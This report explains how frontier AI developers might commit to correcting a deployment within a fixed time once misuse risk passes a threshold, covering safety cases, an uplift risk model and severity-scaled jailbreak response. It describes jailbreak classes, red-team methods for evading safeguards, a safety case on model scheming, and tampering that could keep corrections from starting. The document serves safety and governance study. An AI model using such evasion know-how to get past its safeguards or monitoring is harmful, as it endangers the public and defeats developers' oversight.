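# Commitments by AI developers to correct a deployment within a fixed time after risk passes a threshold

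## What a developer promises when it promises to correct a deployment

A commitment to correct a deployment is a promise by the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to act if the model, once released, turns out to carry more risk of misuse than a stated level. The developer promises to bring the risk back down within a fixed time, either by repairing the protections around the model or by restricting access to it. The promise concerns the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep control of these models and offer them through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. The promise depends on that control, because a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall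 the copies that others have downloaded.

A correction commitment covers the case in which protections were ready and the model passed its tests, but the risk rose anyway. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out the underlying idea in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found very little public work on what a developer should do once a dangerous model was in use. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) judged in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that the voluntary commitments leading developers made in July 2023 left significant gaps in monitoring and incident response after release. Developers' own safety policies have tended to concentrate on the earlier decision to deploy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, for example, commitments to stop deploying a model if worrying capabilities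 emerge before suitable protections are ready.

### The basic terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, such as asking a chatbot for help with a program that will lock up a hospital's computers. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines safeguards as technical interventions that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a system. For example, developers train the model to refuse certain requests and run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They also ban accounts.

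A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak mostly unlocks requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, so the user doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each question.

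Developers use red teams to search for jailbreaks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a red team as a group of people, paid or otherwise rewarded, who safely demonstrate to a developer that they can evade its safeguards. A member might be a contractor who spends weeks trying to get a model to answer a list of questions about pathogens and gives the developer any prompts that work.

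The threshold T is the level of expected harm above which the developer considers the deployment unacceptable. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack, that each success would cost $1 billion, and that access to the safeguarded model raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. The model then adds $2 million of expected damage a year (20 × 0.0001 × $1 billion). If T is $50 million a year, the deployment is acceptable. Expected harm can later pass the threshold even if the developer doesn't change the model. For example, if a jailbreak increases the added chance to one percentage point, expected damage rises to $200 million a year, four times the threshold.

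To show that risk is below such a threshold, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary model open to anyone with a free account. The objective in the sketch is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and the evidence includes capability tests and a report from outside red-teamers. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model and which safeguards are running.

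### Why a model that passed its tests can become unsafe

Before release, a limited number of people test a model for a limited time. Clymer and colleagues point out that a much larger pool of people can look for ways round the safeguards after release. Most of them may mean no harm, but a hobbyist who posts a universal jailbreak gives it to every reader, including the rare one who wants to build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that many jailbreakers publish on the social network X because the alternative is a reward programme whose confidentiality agreement may prevent them from ever discussing their findings. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple, publicly available techniques.

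Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has some interest in the problem looking serious. Anthropic has the opposite interest, but it concedes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that government testers at AISI found that every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way, but that finding a universal jailbreak now took their red-teamers longer than the minutes it first did.

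Risk can also rise while the safeguards hold as well as before, because the model becomes more useful to an attacker. Outside programmers keep writing agent frameworks, which let a model use tools or work through a long task in steps, and AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that new frameworks may let users draw new capabilities from a model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Programs that run the model in a loop no longer stall a few minutes into each hour, and many new products follow. Journalists later discover that one group has been using such programs to destabilise a small country's government. A test of the original model under the original limits would have been unlikely to reveal this risk.

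The sketch by Buhl and colleagues makes some allowance for such gains by including a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once actual progress uses up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. However, the buffer is based on a forecast, and a new jailbreak can appear at any time.

### The range of corrections

A deployment correction is any change to a released model or access to it that lowers the model's risk. O'Brien and colleagues sort corrections into five types, which a developer can combine.

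| Type of correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for a list of approved users |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can handle at once, withdraw customers' ability to retrain it |
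| Use case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut the model off from outside tools, offer only narrower versions |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, power it off, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review |

The right measure depends on the threat. Output filters suit a danger confined to a few texts, such as the design of a pathogen, while a cap on volume suits mass-produced misinformation. Shutdown is the most thorough measure and the most disruptive, since customers' products may stop working, and in some industries an outage could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days. As the paper notes, neither had been available long enough to gather many dependent customers, so it is hard to infer much from them about withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on.

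The paper divides the work around a correction into four stages, adapted from a US government guide to computer security incidents. In the preparation stage, the developer works out how people might misuse the model, sets the thresholds that call for action, arranges fallbacks for customers who cannot do without the service, and writes down who may make which decisions. In one of the paper's hypothetical incidents, the chief executive is asleep when the incident begins, and the leader of the security team consults a playbook written in advance and shuts the model down without further authorisation.

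During monitoring and analysis, the developer gathers data on the model's use and separates real incidents from false alarms. If staff see too many false alarms, they start to ignore the real ones. During execution, the developer makes the correction and warns authorities and customers. During recovery and follow-up, it tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, decides whether to restore service, and works out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

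Execution can mean containment or remediation. Containment limits the spread of the harm and can be as quick as disabling one account. Remediation removes the cause, which may mean retraining the model and then checking that the repair worked and broke nothing else. The distinction matters for any deadline because a developer can often contain a problem in hours without knowing whether remediation will take a week or half a year. Containment may also come too late, since banning a user does not retrieve a pathogen design they have already circulated.

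### The four parts of a commitment

Besides having tools and a plan, a developer that commits to correcting a deployment must specify four things in advance. The trigger is the finding that starts the correction window, and the correction window is the time the developer then has to bring risk back down. The required result is what must be true when the window closes. The default action is what the developer must do if it has no repair ready by then. A complete promise might read: "If our estimate of expected harm reaches T, we will bring it below T within 30 days, or we will restrict access until we have." A promise to "respond promptly to serious risks" defines none of the four parts precisely enough to use.

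Real and proposed wordings fall between these extremes. O'Brien and colleagues give a sample rule for biological weapons, and Anthropic stated in June 2026 how it would handle the most severe class of jailbreaks.

| | Trigger | Correction window | Required result | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete promise | Risk estimate reaches T | 30 days | Risk below T | Restrict access |
| Sample rule of O'Brien and colleagues | Evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent by similar means | None | Exploit resolved or capability removed | Restrict at once: full access only for safety-critical users, an older model for everyone else |
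| Anthropic, most severe jailbreaks | Anthropic confirms the severity | None; work starts "immediately" | Preliminary mitigations under way | None stated |

The sample rule sets no time window for the repair, and safety hardly requires one, because the developer restricts the model before repairing it. A window matters when the model stays available during the repair, because the developer then knowingly tolerates a raised risk for that period to spare its customers an interruption.

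The choice of trigger determines how much of the damage happens before the time limit starts running. Evidence that someone is working on a pathogen may come late. A risk estimate approaching T can provide an earlier trigger, but only if the developer keeps the estimate up to date. Requiring the developer to bring risk below T is a demanding standard, because a developer can patch one reported jailbreak and remain above T if another still works.

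Anthropic's wording is a promise to start work. The promise has substance, because the company also said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. But a developer keeps a promise to start as soon as its engineers begin, however long they then take. O'Brien and colleagues mention that ordinary service contracts may set "response or resolution times" for incidents. A response time runs until the supplier begins to deal with the fault, and a resolution time runs until the fault is gone. They warn that these deadlines, which protect the customer's service, could push a developer to put a dangerous model back online, and they advise writing in exceptions. A correction commitment sets a deadline for protecting the public, which can conflict with a contract's deadline for restoring service.

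No engineer can guarantee in advance that a repair for an unknown jailbreak will exist within 30 days. A developer can promise to finish in that time only because the default action, restricting access, is within its power even when a repair is not. The default action also lets outsiders check on day 31 whether the developer has claimed a result below T or cut access, though they would still depend on its own estimate of the risk. They have no such check on the undertaking, also in Anthropic's post, to "quickly investigate, triage, and notify" government when significant jailbreaks appear. OpenAI's safety framework is even less detailed on this point. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which compares developers' arrangements, records that the framework cites an incident response plan without operational details. Shared practice has been slow to develop since 2023, and *AI Security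 Priorities* (2026) still lists standard playbooks as something the field could produce, covering when to revoke API access or roll a model back to an earlier version.

People disagree about whether developers should make the complete promise, and to whom. Clymer and colleagues treat a fixed window as a premise of the argument that a deployment is safe, and use one month as an admittedly arbitrary placeholder. Anthropic proposes to scale its response to the severity of each jailbreak, but gives no deadline for finishing. Others think deadlines must come from outside the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers "set safeguard update timelines unilaterally", and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts how the US government forced action on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic did not immediately fix a jailbreak and disable access. These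 positions differ on four questions of fact: whether serious harm takes longer than a correction, whether the developer would find out in time that risk had passed the threshold, whether it could reduce the risk within the window, and whether it would keep its promise once that became expensive.

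## The case for a fixed deadline as part of a safety argument

Clymer and colleagues wrote for a developer whose model is dangerous without its safeguards. In early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both said their models were close to this point, and in May Anthropic activated stricter protections for a new release. A developer in this position cannot argue, as Buhl and colleagues do for their hypothetical model, that the model is unable to cause harm, because the developer's own tests show otherwise. It has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level and that the risk will stay there for as long as the model is available.

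Developers already used red teams, but they had no settled way of turning the results into a decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposed misuse safety cases based on red-teaming. It said that red teams could measure how hard a dangerous capability was to reach, but conceded that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the same gap, saying that a developer needs to know what to measure about its safeguards and which values correspond to a given level of risk. The institute helped write the Clymer paper, so its post is not an independent endorsement, and it presents the method as one path among several.

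### Three policies

The paper's hypothetical developer follows three policies. Before release, it tests the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T. After release, it continues to test the safeguards. Red-teamers can then spend months on one line of attack, search social media for other people's jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a real attacker might. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed T, the developer corrects the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

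Testing after release and a promise to correct the deployment depend on each other. Tests can reveal a jailbreak that earlier tests missed, but they don't fix it, and the promise is of little use if the developer has stopped looking for problems. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing to periodic testing because a developer that tests twice a year has to guess how well the safeguards are working between tests. A permanent programme that rewards people for finding jailbreaks could provide continuous testing.

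The month stands for the time a developer conservatively expects to need to notice a problem and deal with it. Clymer and colleagues nonetheless expect developers to respond as quickly as is feasible, even to risks that are still below T.

### Measuring how long the safeguards hold people up

The attackers in this argument are novices, whom the paper defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The paper defines a misuse attempt as a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. Safeguards make the project take longer, and the safeguard evaluation measures how much longer.

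Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of a path to harm, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need. The developer keeps these requests from the team that builds the safeguards, so that the team cannot tune the safeguards to them. Some requests may be too dangerous to show even to a red team. The developer can then use milder substitutes if it can justify them, for example by showing that it trained its safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

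The red-teamers then try to get useful answers out of the safeguarded model. They may reword a request, split it into parts or start with whichever request looks easiest. Real attackers usually need the answers in a certain order, so letting red-teamers choose the order makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. Red-teamers learn their score and can try again after a short wait. Each person's results form a curve that relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

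A red team that doesn't try hard will make weak safeguards look strong. The hypothetical developer therefore pays its contractors a bonus for raising the risk score, drops those who perform much worse than the others, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company. Outside participants in the reward programme earn money only when they succeed.

Account bans should be evaluated separately, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts gets little testing done. In the main evaluation, the developer doesn't ban red-teamers but tells them when it would have, and adds time to their score. A different group estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust the estimate for methods the group cannot legally try. The developer can evaluate its daily patching of known jailbreaks separately in a similar way.

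Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend. The trend gives the time E(r) that a novice would spend evading safeguards to get answers to r requests. E(r) is a random variable because people differ in how quickly they evade the safeguards.

### From effort to expected harm

Evasion time alone may settle an easy case. If an attacker would spend a year on jailbreaks to save a month of laboratory work, experts can conclude that the model isn't worth the trouble to him. For less obvious cases Clymer and colleagues provide an uplift model, in which the yearly risk in any scenario is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average probability of success:

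R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage per successful attempt. The function p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The integral averages the probability of success over all attackers, from those who give up after a few weeks to those who persist for a year.

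The developer needs three versions of p(t). Experts estimate p_none, the curve for a world without the model, from what they know about the threat. They estimate p_pre, the curve for the model without safeguards, with the help of capability tests. The curve for the safeguarded model, p_post, follows from the red-team results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of harmful requests a novice would make each day to the model without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice needs those r/Q days plus the evasion time E(r), and then has the same chance of success. In this risk model, safeguards reduce risk by delaying success until most attackers have given up, so they would not stop an attacker with unlimited patience.

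The uplift, the risk that the safeguarded model adds, is the difference between two of these risks:

U = R_post − R_none

The developer compares U with T. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. One is that the number of attempts a year stays fixed, which would be wrong if news of a jailbreak tempted more people to try. Another is that attempts are independent, which would be wrong if the first person to succeed published the method. They also assume that using AI saves an attacker only time.

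### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a novice sends five requests a day to a model without safeguards. After 10 days he has made 50 requests and has a 1% chance of success. Every attempt lasts longer than two weeks by definition, so every novice completes the 50 requests, and the mean probability of success is 1%. If evading safeguards for 50 requests adds 40 days, a novice doesn't reach that 1% chance until day 50. Suppose that one novice in five persists until then and that the others, having too few answers, have no chance. The mean probability then falls to 0.2%, compared with 0.1% without any model.

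With 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the yearly figures are:

| Scenario | Mean probability of success | Expected damage | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | $20 million | None |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | $200 million | $180 million |
| Model with safeguards | 0.2% | $40 million | $20 million |

If T is $50 million a year, the developer can release the model only with its safeguards. It can also calculate how much the safeguards can weaken before the deployment crosses the threshold. The added risk reaches $50 million when total expected damage reaches $70 million, which corresponds to a mean probability of success of 0.35%. A new jailbreak would push the deployment over the threshold if it raised the share of novices who get their 50 answers from one in five to more than about a third.

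The paper's equation 2 appears to contain a misprint. It should give the risk without any model, but it uses p_pre where p_none belongs. In the example, the printed formula would put the damage in a world without the model at $200 million. The model without safeguards would then appear to add no damage, the safeguarded model would appear to prevent $160 million of damage a year, and every model would pass. The paper lists p_none among its inputs but uses it in none of the equations, and it describes the starting point as a world in which the developer has not deployed the assistant. The correction is therefore safe to make, but a developer that copied the printed formula into its software would get badly wrong answers.

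A more substantive problem is how the paper treats people who give up on the model. It assumes that novices make the same requests with safeguards as without, and only take longer. In the example, this gives the four in five who never get their 50 answers no chance of success. Yet they could abandon the model and work as they would have without it, with a chance of about 0.1%. If they do, the mean probability rises to 0.28%, and the added risk is $36 million instead of $20 million. The deployment still passes, but by a much smaller margin. A developer can fix this by never letting p_post fall below p_none.

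### Where the deadline enters the argument

The uplift model gives an estimate for one moment, but the safety case has to cover the whole time people can use the AI model. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with a tree of claims, in which lower claims support those above them. In these claims, X stands for a class of risk, such as biological attacks, and Y for one pathway to it.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | What the claim contributes |
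|---|---|---|
| C0 | The model does not raise risk in class X above T | The conclusion |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along pathway Y | Limits the argument to a pathway that the developer has tested |
| C2 | Risk through Y stays below T if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies | Covers that pathway |
| C2.1 | The developer will correct the deployment within one month | Puts a limit on how long a problem can grow |
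| C2.2 | The evaluations give a cautious upper limit on risk one month ahead | Shows how far a problem could grow in that time |
| C2.3 | The upper limit for the coming month is below T, and correction within a month keeps risk below T | Joins the forecast to the promise |
| C3 | The developer will maintain or improve the safeguards throughout | Supplies a condition of C2 |

C2.2 contains most of the technical requirements. Test requests must resemble those of real attackers, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones. Red-teamers must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and the model must behave in tests as it does in use. The developer must also be cautious in estimating the effect of bans and choosing inputs for the uplift model. Finally, there must be a limit on the risk that would emerge over the next month or more if all the safeguards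 suddenly stopped working.

That worst case shows why the argument needs the correction promise. If someone published a universal jailbreak today, C2.2 would give the developer reason to believe that risk will stay below T for at least another month, because attackers need time to complete their projects, but it would not cover the time after that. If nobody corrects the deployment, the safeguarded model comes to resemble the model without safeguards, and in the worked example the added risk climbs towards $180 million a year, more than three times the threshold. Without C2.1, C2.3 would cover only the next 30 days. The developer could repeat the claim every month while it remained true, but once it became false, the developer would have no argument that the deployment was safe.

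Under C2.1, the developer starts a correction as soon as the risk forecast for the end of the coming month reaches T, and finishes it within that month. This works only if the correction window is no longer than the forecast period. If the developer can forecast 30 days ahead but takes 45 days to make a correction, risk may be above T for 15 days. The argument therefore needs a fixed number of days, though not necessarily 30, because a promise to act "promptly" can't be compared with the forecast period. A threat that developed more quickly would require a shorter window. In the simulation that Clymer and colleagues use to defend their one-month window, risk takes three months to reach the threshold.

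Unlike the other claims in C2, C2.1 is about what the developer will do. A developer can collect evidence about its red team or its classifiers, but the only evidence the paper cites for C2.1 is the policy itself.

### Two wordings of the trigger

The paper gives two different starting points for the month in C2.1. In the executive summary, it begins when the developer identifies risk "increasing towards the threshold", but in the full safety case it begins when the developer identifies risk "above the threshold". The paper states the correction policy in two other places, and both agree with the summary. One requires a response before estimated risk exceeds T, and the other requires a response when an evaluation predicts that it will.

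The conclusion can depend on whether the developer acts on a forecast or waits for risk to pass the threshold, T. The safeguarded model in the example adds $20 million of risk a year. If a new jailbreak makes this figure rise by $10 million every 30 days, it reaches the $50 million threshold on day 90. A developer that acts on forecasts sees on day 60 that risk will reach T in 30 days. It has until day 90 to correct the deployment, so risk never exceeds T. A developer that waits for risk to pass T starts its 30-day window on day 90 at the earliest and has until day 120, when the figure is $60 million. If it uses the whole window, it still keeps its commitment, although C0 has been false for a month.

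A developer could defend the later trigger by treating T as a limit on the average over a year. Eleven months at $20 million and one at $60 million average about $23 million, well within the limit. However, this would be a different safety case from that of Clymer and colleagues, who plot risk as a rate that changes from day to day, compare that rate with T, and require in C2.3 that risk remain below the threshold.

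The earlier trigger also needs to be more precise. Risk that goes from $20 million to $21 million is "increasing towards the threshold", and a developer that started a full correction at every such movement would be making corrections constantly. The policy's wording is more usable because it depends on a prediction that risk will exceed T, but the developer would also have to say how far ahead it predicts. The month in the paper's explanation includes the time taken to notice the problem, while the month in C2.1 begins only once the developer has identified it. If noticing takes 10 days and correcting takes 30, the developer needs to forecast at least 40 days ahead.

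### How far to trust the numbers

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but they advise caution when the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. The conclusion in the worked example does depend heavily on them. If there are 60 attempts a year instead of 20, the safeguarded AI model adds $60 million and fails.

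Choosing cautious inputs makes a developer less likely to understate the risk, but it can produce false alarms. A developer that doubles its estimates of both attempts and damage raises its estimate of the added risk from $20 million to $80 million and can't release a model that its best estimate puts well below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations of this kind may end up "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason. Repeated false alarms would also make a correction promise harder to keep, since each one would start the time limit for a correction.

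*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving a range for each input, which avoids part of this problem. Experts give a most likely value and an interval, and repeated random draws combine their answers into a distribution that shows the probability that yearly damage will exceed a given sum. A developer could then start a correction when there is, for instance, a one in ten chance of passing T, without making every input as pessimistic as possible. The companion study on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), is also more detailed where Clymer and colleagues use a single curve. Experts estimate the probability of success at each stage of an attack, given success at the stage before, and link these estimates to a model's benchmark scores. This can show which stage a model makes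 easier. It is less convenient for a developer monitoring its safeguards, because a benchmark score doesn't change when someone publishes a jailbreak.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, which makes any such model hard to validate. They also note that putting probabilities on safety cases is difficult because high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. Excluding C2.3, the Clymer tree has ten claims at its lowest level. If each were 95% certain and independent of the others, the chance that all ten held would be about 60%. For that chance to reach 95%, each claim would have to be about 99.5% certain. This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because the claims are not independent and because one slightly optimistic assumption need not push the risk past T. Still, a written policy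 alone could not make anyone 99.5% certain that a company will keep a promise about its own future conduct.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate quantitative measures of confidence to make a safety argument look more rigorous than it is. It proposes recording each reason the argument might fail, called a defeater, with its possible impact and the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can reopen the question if circumstances change. In the Clymer case, an obvious entry would be the assumption that the number of attempts a year is fixed, to be reopened whenever a jailbreak is widely publicised. Murray and colleagues argue, however, that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than words such as "significantly". If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and none appears, people can see that the model needs revision.

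### Criticism from safety engineering

People who work on safety in older industries complain more broadly that writers on AI have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument. AI safety cases, by contrast, have tended to rest on the developer's failure to find anything wrong with a finished model. Feakins and colleagues fear that this could lead to "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the company has already taken. They see a similar worry in the work of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety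 cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

The complaint applies only in part to the Clymer case. Continuous testing and the correction promise extend the argument well past release, a period that Feakins and colleagues say most AI safety cases neglect. However, the case takes the model as given and includes little about training choices that might have made it less dangerous. Several of its claims are also supported only by the words "expert assessment". Feakins and colleagues object to attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument for how it supports the claim, and C2.1, which merely refers to the developer's policies, is open to the same objection.

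British safety regulation also offers an alternative to a fixed threshold, the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The responsible party keeps reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. A developer following this principle would not delay fixing a jailbreak just because it had 30 days to do so, or ignore one because the total risk remained below T. Clymer and colleagues also favor responding quickly, but a developer could satisfy every claim in their tree and still take the full 30 days each time.

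The closest thing to a practical test of these criticisms is a review of a safety case about a different danger. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The six reviewers praised the company for publishing the argument but found many gaps. The company had not defined "severe harm" or estimated the risks it left unresolved, and it had relied on tests that gave only weak support to claims about behaviour in real use. The reviewers recommended that a safety case state which observations would invalidate it.

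The Clymer case does better on some of these points. It has a place for a numerical definition of acceptable harm, and it specifies a response to a forecast above T. It does worse on assurance about the organisation. The reviewers argued that product tests can never justify releasing a system capable of severe harm without assurance about the organisation behind it and the processes it follows. Red-teaming a model cannot show whether the company will withdraw it within a month if it is profitable.

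The review took six people about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total, to complete a single round of comments. Outsiders working on that schedule could not review a safety case within a one-month correction window. They would have to examine the trigger, the forecast and the default action before release, and check during the window only whether the developer was following them.

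At present they would seldom have the documents to do so. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a later paper by some of the same people, found that business customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they build on, but that frontier developers do not make them available. It adds that attacking the assurance process can itself lead to harm. For a correction promise, that process includes the red team's reports and the software that turns them into a risk estimate. Someone who tampered with either could prevent the correction period from ever starting.

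### A lower bar, and what developers have adopted

Because full safety cases take so much work, some people have proposed something simpler. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, accepts that full safety cases require deep risk modelling and stringent testing, and sets a minimum standard in the meantime. A model should include the defences already common in the industry against attacks that anyone can readily find. Testers can check this with thousands of jailbreak prompts, without estimating how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage they would do. FAR.AI states that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure. The standard also provides no threshold of expected harm from which to derive a deadline. A developer could use it to detect obvious failures quickly, but would still need an argument like that of Clymer and colleagues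 to decide how long repairs could safely take.

Developers have moved some way towards safety cases since 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By November, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing model releases. OpenAI describes safety reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and then to public release. The month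 in the Clymer case begins after a model has passed all such reviews, when customers already depend on it and the company has to decide whether to withdraw some of it.

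## The case for response scaled to severity, without a fixed deadline

Anthropic proposes to decide how fast to act on a jailbreak by judging how much harm it could do. It is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A developer using the scale would rate each new jailbreak and work on the worst ones first. It would not have to commit to a deadline for fixing any of them.

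### Why one deadline may not suit every jailbreak

Jailbreaks differ widely in what they allow. A minor one might get a model to list the public services running on a company's website, which the model would otherwise refuse to do as a precaution. At the other extreme, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. A thirty-day limit would leave the second jailbreak open far too long, and would take engineers away from more important work if applied to the first.

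Anthropic also expects most jailbreaks to do little harm and some to unlock a specific harmful behaviour. On 30 June 2026 it reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for its model Claude Fable 5. This is limited evidence, because the public had been able to use the model for only about three days before a government order led Anthropic to suspend it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks, and say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their work. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found large differences in the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, so one company's experience may not apply to another's.

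Even if most jailbreaks are minor, most of the risk could come from the few serious ones. A developer that handles reports in order of severity can give those few its full attention, while one that handles them in order of due date may not.

Corrections also have drawbacks, and in cybersecurity some of these affect the people defending against attacks. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. The two in between are "dual use", covering work that both attackers and defenders do. For example, some defenders are paid to test whether they can break into a network, but the same test is a crime without permission, and a classifier often can't tell whether permission was given. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to block one reported jailbreak, the classifier flagged more harmless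 requests during routine coding and debugging. A team with a deadline a few days away has less time to reduce such errors and more reason to block every request that resembles the jailbreak.

Anthropic's own history offers some evidence that deadlines can harm the quality of safety work. The first version of its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to test its models every three months. In an October 2024 review of how well it had followed that version, included in Anthropic (2026), the company said it had finished one round three days late and that the delay had let its staff improve how they drew out the models' abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. This supports the case for flexibility, but it also shows a developer missing its own deadline and responding by doubling the time allowed.

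These arguments are strongest against a deadline that starts whenever someone reports a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues propose a window that opens only when the estimated risk of the whole deployment is about to reach T. A jailbreak that unlocks only a list of public web services would barely change that estimate, so the developer could leave it for months without breaking its promise. The developers' objection still has some force, because a month is too long for a threat that can do its damage in a day, but this supports a shorter limit in such cases.

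### What developers have promised so far

Developers' published safety frameworks are organised mainly around what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how member companies specify the level of ability at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. These levels determine which safeguards a model needs, but a jailbreak can make those safeguards fail without changing the model's level.

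The exact wording of a framework is beginning to matter outside the company that wrote it, because new laws increasingly use frameworks to hold companies to account and incorporate them into reporting requirements (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A law that requires a company to report on its own framework adds little if the framework contains no definite commitment about corrections.

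Anthropic's policy used to require "rapid remediation" for models that needed the company's stricter safeguards. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep the system from meaningfully helping anyone to cause a catastrophe. The requirement didn't set a number of days, but it defined what counted as fast enough, so a critic could have used it to argue that a particular repair had come too late.

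In October 2024, Anthropic described a plan, which it called non-binding, for repairing its defences against jailbreaks. Once its monitoring systems or its reward programme for outside researchers detected a new jailbreak, engineers would start on a patch, retraining the classifiers and testing them against the new technique. If an immediate patch was not possible, they could change the model's standing instructions to reinforce its safety rules.

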